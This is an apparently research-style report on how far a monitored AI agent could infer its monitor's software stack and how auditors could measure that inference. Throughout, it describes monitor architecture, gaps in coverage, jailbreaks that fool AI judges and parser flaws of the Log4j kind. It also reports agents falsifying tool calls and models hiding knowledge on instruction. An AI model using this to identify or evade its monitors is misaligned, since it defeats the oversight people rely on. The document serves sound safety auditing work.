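# How much a monitored model can infer about its monitor's software stack

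## What a monitor's software stack is and what there is to know about it

A monitor is the system with which an AI laboratory records, transmits and analyses what one of its models does. Laboratories build monitors because they now give much of their own work to agents, which are AI models that act through tools. Agents run commands, edit files and launch experiments, often for hours with nobody watching, and they can do damage by mistake. They could also do damage on purpose, if training left them with aims their developers never intended. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering inside the company at any one time in August 2026.

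The monitored model is the model under observation. The monitor's software stack is the layers of programs, libraries and data formats that make up the monitor. Some writers use the word "monitor" more narrowly. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, uses it to mean only the AI model that reads transcripts (the written records of agents' sessions) and flags the suspicious ones. Here, that model is one component among many, and most of the others are ordinary logging software of the kind any company uses.

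The monitored model may have some information about this software. It was trained on a great deal of public code and documentation, and it processes prompts, files and error messages as it works. How much it could infer depends first on what there is to know, which is easiest to see by following a single record through the layers.

### One record, from tool call to reviewer

Suppose an agent fixing a failing test suite decides to delete a directory of old results. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here the command line) and gives the command to run.

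The capture layer is the program that records what the model does. Engineers can put it in the harness, which is the program that passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results, or lower down, in the operating system of the machine where the command runs. The choice matters because capture in the harness records what the model asked for, which can differ from what the machine did, as recorded by capture in the operating system. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that agents had learned to falsify their tool calls, so that the commands and outputs in a transcript no longer matched what the agent had done. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that this affected roughly 7%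 of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. The investigators also estimated that about 10% of agent activity never reached the transcripts, because containers (the disposable environments in which agents run) reset or runs ended early.

The logging layer turns the captured event into a record with named fields: the time, the agent's identifier, the tool, the command, the result, and perhaps the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. The laboratory's software fills in the time and the identifier. The model wrote the command and the reasoning, and the result may well contain a file the model wrote earlier.

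Serialization converts a record from a structure in memory into a sequence of bytes that can be stored or transmitted. The format may be JSON, which represents fields and values as readable text, or a more compact binary format. JSON uses a quotation mark to end a text value, so the serializer has to put a backslash before any quotation mark in the model's text, such as one inside a command. Otherwise, the receiving program will treat it as the end of the value. The stream of serialized records sent to the monitor is called telemetry.

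In some designs the telemetry then crosses a one-way link, which carries records to the monitor and nothing back. The strict version is physical, such as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the agent's end and only a receiver at the monitor's. A firewall rule or write-only queue is weaker because it works only while it is configured correctly. Since no acknowledgement can return, engineers have to number the records so that gaps can be detected, and send spare copies to fill them. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, builds a design pattern called silent monitoring on such a channel. The monitor collects actions, tool calls and network activity, but it never queries the agent, changes the agent's inputs or rewards, or writes findings to storage the agent can reach. Lu's monitor may still trigger a shutdown, and Lu warns that the agent may recognise the monitoring anyway, so a one-way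 link reduces what the model can observe but does not eliminate it.

A parser at the receiving end turns the bytes back into records. It is often a different program from the serializer, perhaps written in a different programming language, and the two need to share only the format. The parser is also the first program on the monitor's side to interpret bytes that the monitored model partly chose. Security engineers have long worried about parsers for this reason, since a parser must handle every possible input sensibly, including inputs that no honest sender would produce. The stack then stores the records in files or a database, with an index so that someone can later retrieve everything one agent did on a given afternoon.

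Analysis usually starts with methods that need little computation and moves to ones that need more. Rules are fixed tests that a program can apply in bulk, such as a search for a certain pattern of characters. An AI judge is a language model that reads a transcript and marks it as suspicious or not, following instructions about what to look for. Anthropic used both in 2026 when it searched about 481 million stored transcripts for more cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan for traces of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, and an AI model then reviewed those. In a separate post, Anthropic describes hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarises interactions and then summarises the summaries. This helps the people who decide what to read notice harms spread over many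 exchanges, such as a click farm.

Few records reach a human reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50, or one in 2,000. GovAI points out that further filters between the judge and the human reviewer can discard transcripts the judge had flagged. The record of the deleted directory would most likely stay in storage without anyone reading it.

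Text that the model wrote passes through nearly all of these layers, but they handle it very differently. A one-way link moves the bytes regardless of their meaning. Serializers, parsers and databases react to a few special characters and to length. A rule compares the text with a pattern. The AI judge processes the text as language, so a sentence that has no effect on a database can still influence the judge. The reviewer's screen, usually a web page, has to display the text without treating any of it as page code.

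A layer here is a stage that a record passes through. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) instead uses "layers" to mean five kinds of things to observe, from a model's internal activations down to the timing of operations on graphics processors. A monitor could observe any of the five and use the same logger, format and parser for its records.

### Stopping an action, or reading about it later

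Whether the directory still exists when the judge reads the record depends on the kind of monitoring.

Online monitoring runs while the agent works. When it is blocking, the harness holds a tool call until a check returns a verdict. Lu describes supervisors, which may be AI systems or people, that assess a proposed action. Based on their assessments, the surrounding controls allow the action, block it or pause it for human review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company deployed after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

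Offline monitoring reviews finished transcripts, after the agent has carried out its actions. This lets reviewers choose what to read and when. In the setting of *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), no person could have meaningfully reviewed all 2,493 interactions with an AI system as they happened, while later review let people skip most of them. Only live oversight lets the overseer withhold or override an output, but people often forgo it. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work and relied on checking the results, probably because they delegated small tasks that finished quickly. Checking afterward is reasonable for a bad line of code, which a developer can remove. It works poorly for irreversible harm because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, the harm may already have happened by the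 time anyone reviews the transcript.

The two kinds also need different software. A blocking monitor has to answer within moments, and its answer reaches the agent, even if only as a command that did not run. That answer is a return signal, meaning anything the model can observe that depends on what the monitor did, so the part of the monitor that does the blocking cannot sit behind a strict one-way link. An offline monitor can take hours and send nothing back. Laboratories run both. Anthropic's April 2026 account of the risks from its model Claude Mythos Preview treats asynchronous (offline) monitoring and blocking interventions as separate defences. An agent that runs into a block therefore learns something about the blocking software, which may share no code with the offline monitor that reads its transcripts.

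### Six levels of knowledge

Saying that a model "knows about its monitor" can mean at least six things. The table describes each one for an invented monitor, using the parser as the main example from the third level on.

| Level | What the model would know | In the invented monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That a monitor exists | Someone or something checks this work |
| 2 | What the monitor looks at | It covers tool calls and their results, but not the model's reasoning |
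| 3 | Which kind of component it uses | Telemetry arrives as JSON, so there is a JSON parser |
| 4 | Which product | The parser is one particular open-source library |
| 5 | Which version and configuration | The release is two years old, with a set limit on the size of a record |
| 6 | Which secret values | The key that authenticates records, the score at which the judge raises a flag, the schedule on which the monitor samples transcripts |

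Each level needs its own evidence. A model could be certain of the first and only guess at the fourth, and it could learn something about coverage without being able to name a single program. Yet people often treat evidence for level one as evidence for level four. Someone who reads that a model "realised it was being watched" can easily come away thinking that it also understood how the monitoring system works.

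In February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model had begun to leave notes for "the reviewer" in its answers and code comments, even when the task didn't mention a reviewer. Anthropic's explanation is that some training tasks did mention a reviewer in the prompt, and the habit spread from those to the rest. If so, the notes may not reflect any inference about the monitor. At most they show level one, and they contain no information about a parser or a log format. Pistillo and colleagues count models' growing ability to recognise evaluations among the reasons for concern about oversight. That ability should be interpreted with the same caution, because recognising a task as a test doesn't tell a model what software records its answers.

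Anthropic's April account provides evidence in the other direction. The company asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses of its monitoring, and they did not name the ones it had in mind. The question revealed that monitoring existed, which is level one, but the models still missed facts that belong mainly to levels two and five. This is modest evidence, because a model that guesses badly without context may do better with clues from real work, and guessing a weakness is different from guessing a component. Anthropic also acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage.

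Configuration should be a separate level from the product because the same product can behave in opposite ways under different settings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes classifiers meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic began deploying models with these safeguards in May 2025, but the classifiers stayed off until April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. For those eleven months, someone who knew everything about the classifiers except their settings would have wrongly predicted that they were screening these exchanges.

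### Why the level matters for security

A software flaw usually belongs to one product and a range of its versions, so public security advisories name the program, the affected releases and the release that contains the repair. An adversary who knows the product and version can look up known flaws or study the source code for new ones, but one who knows only that the monitor contains some parser has no particular flaw to try. If the monitored model cannot get past level three, then, its ignorance might protect the monitor. This matters more here than for most software deep inside a company, because the model supplies part of the parser's input by doing its job and so doesn't have to break in anywhere to reach it.

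Not every weakness follows this pattern. In spring 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring from the inside, and Charnock and colleagues relay two of the findings. The first is that basic jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to mislead a language model, reliably fooled the AI judges. Level three may be enough for this kind of weakness, since it seems to come from using a language model as a judge more than from any one release. The second is that a flaw in the logic that sorted agent traffic made some traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. It is a level-five fact, and no public advisory would list it because the logic was the company's own.

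Laboratories do rely on such ignorance. Anthropic writes that its offline monitoring and related measures "rely to a significant extent on security by obscurity", meaning that they depend on an adversary not knowing how the system works. It left details of the known gaps out of the public version of its account to keep them out of search results and later models' training data. That version does name the judge model and give approximate sampling rates. Anthropic was evidently willing to disclose level four and part of level five, but withheld the part of level five that it thought a model could use. Kerckhoffs's principle is a stricter rule from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even when an adversary knows everything about it except a replaceable key. A monitor that met this standard could not depend on the secrecy of anything below level six.

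## How to measure what a model can infer

A model that knows its monitor contains a parser may be unsure which one. It might assign 60% probability to one library and spread the rest over several others. Measuring what a model can infer therefore means measuring how much probability it assigns to the correct component, and how that probability changes when the model has more information.

### What one clue is worth

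The prior is the probability a model gives to each possible component before it sees any specific evidence. Bayes' rule states how evidence should change it. For any two candidates,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the probability of the first candidate divided by the probability of the second before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same fraction afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first candidate is in use, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is. A likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however striking the evidence looks.

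In a hypothetical example, a monitor sends its telemetry in one of four formats: JSON or XML, which are text formats, or Protocol Buffers or MessagePack, which are binary. During an unrelated task, the model reads that engineers must update a shared schema, a description of the fields in each record, before they add a field. Suppose this remark is three times as likely if the monitor uses Protocol Buffers as with any of the other three formats.

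| Format | Prior | Relative likelihood of the remark | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Protocol Buffers | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| MessagePack | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| XML | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The odds of Protocol Buffers against JSON go from 1:2 to 3:2. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.50, gives the probabilities for all four formats.

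Shannon entropy puts a number on the uncertainty that remains:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

p is the probability of one candidate, log₂ p is the exponent to which 2 is raised to get p, and Σ sums p log₂ p over all the candidates. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the minus sign makes H positive. H is measured in bits: a fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, four equally likely formats have 2 bits, and a format known with certainty has 0 bits.

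The priors in the example give 1.74 bits and the posteriors give 1.62. The remark changes the model's best guess from JSON to Protocol Buffers, but the chance that the best guess is right stays at 50%. The remark still helps, because the model would be right only a third of the time if it ignored the remark and stayed with JSON.

A clue can leave the model less certain. If the remark had been three times as likely under XML instead, entropy would have risen to 1.87 bits, and the best guess (still JSON) would have dropped to 42%. An auditor should therefore judge a source of information by its mutual information, the average fall in entropy over everything the source might have shown, rather than by one clue. Suppose the schema remark appears with 60% of monitors that use Protocol Buffers and 20% of the others. Its absence is weak evidence too, and averaging over both cases gives a mutual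 information of about 0.10 bits. With this source, the best guess is right 55% of the time instead of 50%.

In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) applies the same measure to cues that distinguish a safety evaluation from real use, and warns that weak cues may become reliable when a model can combine many of them. For example, three independent clues as strong as the schema remark would multiply the odds by 27, raising the probability of Protocol Buffers from 25% to 90%. Three documents that copy the same sentence would count as only one clue, because they aren't independent.

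### From one component to the whole stack

Suppose a monitor has five layers and a model can name the component in each with 70% accuracy. If being right about one layer has no bearing on being right about the others, the chance of naming all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Choices about the layers of a real stack tend to be related. A team that writes in one programming language will usually pick a logger, a serializer and a parser from that language's libraries, and some products come as a set. A correct guess about one layer therefore makes correct guesses about the others more likely. If getting the logger right raised the chance for each of the other four layers to 90%, the model would guess the whole stack correctly 46% of the time (0.7 × 0.9⁴), even with overall accuracy in each layer still at 70%. The limit for the whole stack is also 70%, which the model would reach if the five choices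 always came as a package.

However, an adversary may not need the whole stack, because one correctly identified component with a known flaw could be enough. With five independent layers, the chance of getting at least one right is 99.8%. Correlation between guesses raises the chance of getting the whole stack right, but it lowers the chance of getting at least one layer right to about 90%, because wrong guesses also cluster. An auditor who reports only the 17% chance of identifying the whole stack would make the monitor look much better hidden than it is.

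### A test that removes one source at a time

An auditor who knows the monitor's real stack could measure what a model infers about it by asking the model. This design combines existing methods and is not an established benchmark. It most closely resembles a task in *AwarenessBench* (2026), in which a model uses cues in a text to judge whether it is in training, evaluation or deployment. To test inferences about a monitor, the auditor would replace those three stages with a list of candidate components for each layer of the stack.

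The model should give a probability for every candidate. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) provides a suitable prompt, which has the model list several possible answers, always including "None of the above", with confidences that add up to 1. A single confidence figure is less useful. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models mostly gave confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Asking for a full distribution improved scores on several datasets with fixed answers, though one small model did worse on olympiad mathematics.

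The auditor then compares the probabilities with the truth. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability the model states for its chosen answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that guesses at random among four options and states 25% scores 0.1875 on average. A model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to its answer.

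The log score shares that property and is measured in bits. It is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the true component. In the invented example, if the monitor uses Protocol Buffers, the model's score improves from 2 bits to 1 after the schema remark, so the remark gave the model one bit of information. If the monitor uses JSON, the score worsens from 1 bit to 1.58 because the remark was misleading.

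Next, the auditor repeats the questions with the system prompt removed, then with the documents removed, then with no access to the environment. The change in log score shows what each source contributed. With all of them gone, the model has only its training and any clues in the questions.

Removing sources one at a time can miss information that appears in more than one of them. If the system prompt and a document both name the log format, removing either one has no effect, but removing both greatly reduces what the model can infer. With three sources there are only eight combinations, so the auditor can test them all.

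Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to print the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it printed the sign 99.7% of the time. Adding a statement to the system prompt that this was not an evaluation reduced the rate to 0.1%, but a statement that the model was in deployment left it at 98.3%.

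In Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues' *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a system prompt announcing a test made 21 of 35 models worse at telling evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, and 14 better. A drop in score after a source is removed may therefore come mostly from the altered prompt rather than the lost information. Replacing the source with neutral text of similar length and style would help separate the two effects.

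### Why a score can mislead

A low score may mean that the model is withholding what it knows. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to underperform on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and its accuracy dropped from 58.6% to 15.6%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model must have known some of the right answers to avoid them so consistently. Adding a line to the prompt about being in deployment recovered 83% of the lost accuracy. A model could hide its knowledge more carefully by reporting its priors and ignoring the clues, and a score alone would not reveal this. Because the model was told to underperform, these results show that models can hide knowledge, but not how often they would choose to.

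A model's answers also depend on what it thinks a test is measuring. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that used a test of whether models respect warnings. The model succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where it worked out that aim, but in only 22.8% of those where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Similarly, a model that thinks questions about a parser are testing its discretion might decline to answer or give vague probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* counts refusals as random guesses, because leaving them out would make models that refuse hard questions look better. This is sensible for measuring calibration, but in a security audit a refusal is not evidence of ignorance, so the auditor should report refusals separately. The score on the remaining questions is best read as a lower limit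 on what the model can infer.

A question about the monitor's parser reveals to the model that there is a monitor and that it has a parser. Asking therefore measures what a model can work out when prompted, which may differ a good deal from what it works out unprompted. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and its successor Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

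High scores can mislead too. A model that always names the most popular library is right whenever the laboratory uses it. By the earlier calculation, a model with 70% accuracy per layer gets a whole five-layer stack right about one time in six. Asking the same question a hundred times doesn't help, because all hundred answers concern the same stack. Good calibration, meaning that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, doesn't rule out luck either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model looks perfectly calibrated if it states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even though its confidence is then the same for right and wrong answers.

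To distinguish inference from prior assumptions, the auditor can build several mock monitors with randomly chosen components and check whether the model's probabilities change with the components. If the model's answer is JSON in every case, it reflects a prior. If the probabilities shift towards Protocol Buffers for the mock monitors that use them, the model is picking up a clue, which the auditor can locate by removing sources of information.

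Mock monitors also reduce the damage from publishing an audit. Published questions and answers can end up in the training data of a later model, which may then score well by recall. If the audit used the real monitor, the answers would also disclose its stack. A mock monitor's components are chosen at random for each audit, so answers from an earlier one are of little use. The test's design could still leak, and Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that models with knowledge of how evaluations are designed may score as safer even when they never mention being tested.

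But a model that found a leaked answer might have solved the problem without it. When Anthropic corrected its results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the problems, and the model still solved 8.

### Looking for knowledge the model does not state

If a model might not report its inferences, an auditor can try to read them from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Researchers have used probes to look for information such as the sentiment of a text or the truth of a statement, and more recently to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They usually score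 an evaluation-awareness probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen evaluation prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Early results were encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues' best probe on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.829. Another of their probes classified as test-like every prompt in a test about insider trading and 37% of those in a test about lying. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found at least one layer where a probe scored above 0.7 in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

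These probes may detect a prompt's layout rather than its purpose. Benchmark questions have a characteristic layout, with lettered options and fixed templates, that ordinary requests seldom share. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote ordinary user requests as benchmark questions, and a standard probe classed 94.5% of them as evaluations. A probe trained on data in which layout and purpose varied independently classed only 7.2% that way. So the activations contained information about purpose, but the standard probe had relied on layout. The experiment covered one model, with 8 billion parameters.

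Even a sound probe may reveal little about what a model will say or do. Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with how much test awareness each answer showed. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in any model or layer, which is about what a random direction in the activations would give. Nayan and colleagues found that probes could still separate evaluation from deployment almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, after rewrites had pushed the accuracy of the models' own answers below chance, so the networks contained information that the models did not use to answer.

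Donnelly and colleagues built their § model to address a more basic problem, which is that nobody can check a probe for unspoken awareness without knowing when the awareness is present. The § sign provides that information. The researchers tested ten probes and two newer tools, the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words, and Activation Oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations. Across four sets of prompts, the best versions of the probes, the lens and the oracles reached median AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively, and on one set none did clearly better than chance. They consider this an easy case because their model relied on conspicuous cues. But this is only one model with an artificial habit, so the figures may not carry over to awareness that arises in ordinary training.

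Laboratories use such methods on their strongest models anyway, because a model's written output is an incomplete guide to what it has inferred. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that, for the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that verbalized suspicion of being tested was also higher in Mythos 5.2 than in other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic had tried something similar earlier, and thezvi's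 *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes its finding that suppressing the internal representation of being tested made some misaligned behaviour modestly more common, with limited effects elsewhere.

All these problems would be harder to solve for a probe that tests whether a model knows its monitor's components. The auditor could label each mock monitor with the format it actually uses, but not with the format the model has inferred. A probe trained to separate JSON monitors from the rest might only detect JSON in the prompt, much as Devbunova's standard probe detected lettered options. If the probe found nothing, that would show only that one kind of classifier could not extract the information from one part of the network, as Santos-Grueiro stresses.

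## How far common open-source software makes the stack guessable

A model with no clues about its monitor can still guess the monitor's components better than chance. Engineers assemble most software from open-source libraries, which are packages of code that anyone may read and reuse, and for many jobs a few libraries are far more popular than the rest. A good initial estimate is therefore based on how often comparable teams choose each component.

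### How common the common components are

The *2026 OSSRA Report* (2026) from Black Duck, a company that sells tools for finding open-source code in software, covers 947 commercial codebases in 17 industries. Of these codebases, 98% contained open-source components, and the average application had 1,180 of them, up from 911 in the previous report. The averages may not carry over to an AI laboratory, because some of the audits were for mergers and acquisitions and Black Duck profits when customers worry about open source. But a monitor with no open-source parts would be very unusual.

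A model would need figures on individual libraries to guess which parts a monitor uses. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, and Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science have ranked the most widely used libraries in a series of censuses. Bly (2024) announced the third in *Open Source Usage Trends and Security Challenges Revealed in New Study*. The second census's preliminary report, *Vulnerabilities in the Core* (2020), listed the ten most used packages outside JavaScript. Two of them handle logging and another two read and write JSON. All ten are Java packages, so the list is little help in guessing the parts of a monitor written in Python, and a model would have to guess the programming language first.

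A ranking also doesn't show how likely the top candidate is. Black Duck's audits give a rough indication. The most widespread single flaw appeared in 35% of codebases, so the library that contains it must be at least that common. Figures of this size put one candidate well ahead of the others, but guessing it could still easily be wrong. They also describe commercial software in general, and a team building a monitor may choose differently.

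### Log4j and attacks that need no identification

An attacker with many targets can act on a guess about their software even if it is wrong for some of them. In December 2021, a flaw became public in Log4j, a free logging library for Java programs. The flaw, which received a severity score of 10 out of 10, let an attacker take control of a machine by getting certain text into its logs. Many programs log text that strangers send them, so an attacker often needed no other access.

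*Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (Wetter and Ringland, Google, 2021) found that the Log4j flaw affected over 17,000 packages, about 4% of Maven Central, the main public repository of Java software. The median security advisory affects less than 0.1% of that repository. Most of the affected packages depended on Log4j only indirectly, through other packages, so many organisations struggled to find out whether they were running it. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board noted in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that no complete list of Log4j's users existed. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, and the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

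Attackers trying to exploit the Log4j flaw had no list of who used the software, but it was so widespread that it made sense to try everywhere. Within days, the security company Check Point reported attempts against more than 40% of corporate networks worldwide.

Like those attackers, a monitored model produces text that ends up in someone else's logs, but it has only one monitor. If one system in ten has a certain flaw, an attacker who tries a thousand systems can expect about a hundred successes. A model that tries the same flaw on its monitor has a 10% chance of success, and a failed attempt may stay in the stored telemetry for a reviewer to find. The software's popularity alone was enough for the attackers of 2021, but a model would have good reason to be more certain before trying anything.

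### Standards and tools that are public by design

Some parts of a monitoring stack are public because tools from different makers have to exchange records. OpenTelemetry, a widely adopted open standard for telemetry, specifies the structure of a record, the names of many of its fields and a protocol, based on Protocol Buffers, for sending it. Its conventions for generative AI include field names for the model, the tool it called and the number of tokens (word fragments) it processed. A model that knew the standard and knew that its monitor followed it could predict much of the layout of a record it had never seen.

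A monitor may not follow the standard. Sisodia compared five recent research contributions on observing AI systems and found that they had no shared data model.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published much of the software it uses to evaluate models. The main piece is Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluating language models, described in UK AISI's *Inspect*. UK AISI's *Log Files* documents the records Inspect produces, which contain the task, the model, the time, every input and output, the score and any error, in a structure based on JSON. By default, Inspect saves them in a binary file, typically an eighth the size of the plain-text version, in a folder called "logs". UK AISI also provides versions of its documentation meant for language models, so that users can ask a model for help. A model could therefore know the format in detail before encountering one of the files,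 although this depends on how much it remembers of such documents.

UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and that METR built its cloud evaluation platform on Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect. In 2024, when it had just over 50 contributors, UK AISI said they already included frontier laboratories. Transluce's *Inspect* explains how Docent, an analysis tool from that research organisation, can import Inspect's log files. The playbook also describes how UK AISI isolates untrusted programs and audits calls to model providers, and links to the code where it exists. UK AISI says that companies use ControlArena, its software for experiments on controlling AI agents, which is closer than Inspect to the work of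 an internal monitor.

All this is indirect evidence about what a laboratory runs internally, because Apollo and METR are outside evaluators and evaluation differs from monitoring. An evaluation framework runs prepared tasks and scores the results, while an internal monitor has to keep up with thousands of agents doing open-ended work for which nobody has written correct answers in advance.

Laboratories' contributions to Inspect show that some of their engineers know the tool and perhaps test models with it. These contributions would be strong evidence about monitors only if laboratories whose monitors use Inspect's format were much more likely to contribute than other laboratories. Every laboratory that tests models has a reason to improve a shared testing tool, so the likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1. A model can reasonably consider Inspect's log format a candidate and give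 it more probability than an obscure format.

### Monitors that models helped to write

Models now write a large share of new code, which could make that code easier for other models to predict. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. *AIDev* (2026) collects 932,791 pull requests (proposed code changes) that coding agents wrote in 116,211 public GitHub repositories. If Claude models wrote most of a monitor, another Claude model might predict the monitor's components by considering what it would have chosen.

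This works only if the company-wide figure holds for the monitor and if the model, rather than an engineer, chose the components. Models must also choose consistently, and the model doing the guessing must tend to favor the same components as the one that wrote the code.

There is fairly strong evidence that different models choose the same libraries. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks whose descriptions did not mention the libraries in the reference solutions. They told the models to use an external library, collected three answers per task and counted the libraries the code imported. All eight models most often imported NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, which handle numerical work, tables and charts. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not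 use it. The models also chose older libraries over fast-growing rivals. Pandas (2010) appeared in answers to 58% of tasks, while Polars (2020), which does similar work, never appeared.

The overuse of NumPy is better evidence of a habit than the small number of libraries each model used. The researchers stress that each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, though more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads. That comparison overstates the point because the reference solutions used only 34 libraries, which suggests the tasks did not call for many more.

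In a second experiment, the models wrote the initial code for five kinds of project, 100 times each. The experiment included two pairs of models from the same developer, which allows a small test of whether related models make similar choices. The table shows the share of responses that used a particular library.

| Project and library | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-turbo |
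|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: SQLAlchemy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deep learning: PyTorch | 100% | 25% | 3% | 7% |
| Distributed computing: Dask | 24% | 89% | 73% | 31% |
| Web server: Flask | 39% | 69% | 98% | 100% |

These four rows give little sign that sharing a developer makes a model much better at predicting another's choices. For the database, a model from either developer could have predicted any other model's choice. For deep learning, Sonnet always used PyTorch, but if it had expected the same of Haiku, it would have been right only a quarter of the time. Haiku's use of Dask was closer to GPT-4o-mini's than to Sonnet's, though the two OpenAI models did agree closely on the web server. All the models shared the overwhelming preferences, and other choices often differed even between models from the same developer. Most of what a model could predict about another model's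 code would then come from the general popularity of libraries, which would help it just as much in predicting code that people wrote.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and no project in the study involved logging or serialization. Newer models may have different preferences, and a monitor may contain code written by several generations of models. Twist and colleagues expect future models to have similar preferences unless training and evaluation change.

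A model can guess the programming language more confidently. On general coding tasks that named no language, the eight models used Python for 90% to 97% of solutions. The researchers then chose five projects for which Python was a poor choice because they needed speed or direct control of memory. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for such work. Knowing the language considerably narrows the likely choices for the other layers. For example, Python comes with its own modules for logging and JSON, so a Python monitor may use those instead of external libraries.

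A model may not be able to report these habits accurately, though. When Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best libraries for a project, its ranking was significantly correlated with its actual use in only 9 of the 40 cases. For languages there was no significant correlation, and the top recommendation matched the most used language in 7 of 40 cases. An auditor who asks a model to name a monitor's likely components may therefore get a different list from the components the model would use in its own code. The auditor can find out what the model would build by default by having it write a mock component several times and counting the libraries it uses.

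### Who chose the library

Most professional coding agents start from an existing project. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents, drawn from the AIDev collection and limited to repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the narrow range of libraries that models use in self-contained tasks, and suggest that agents choose more broadly because they can see the whole project.

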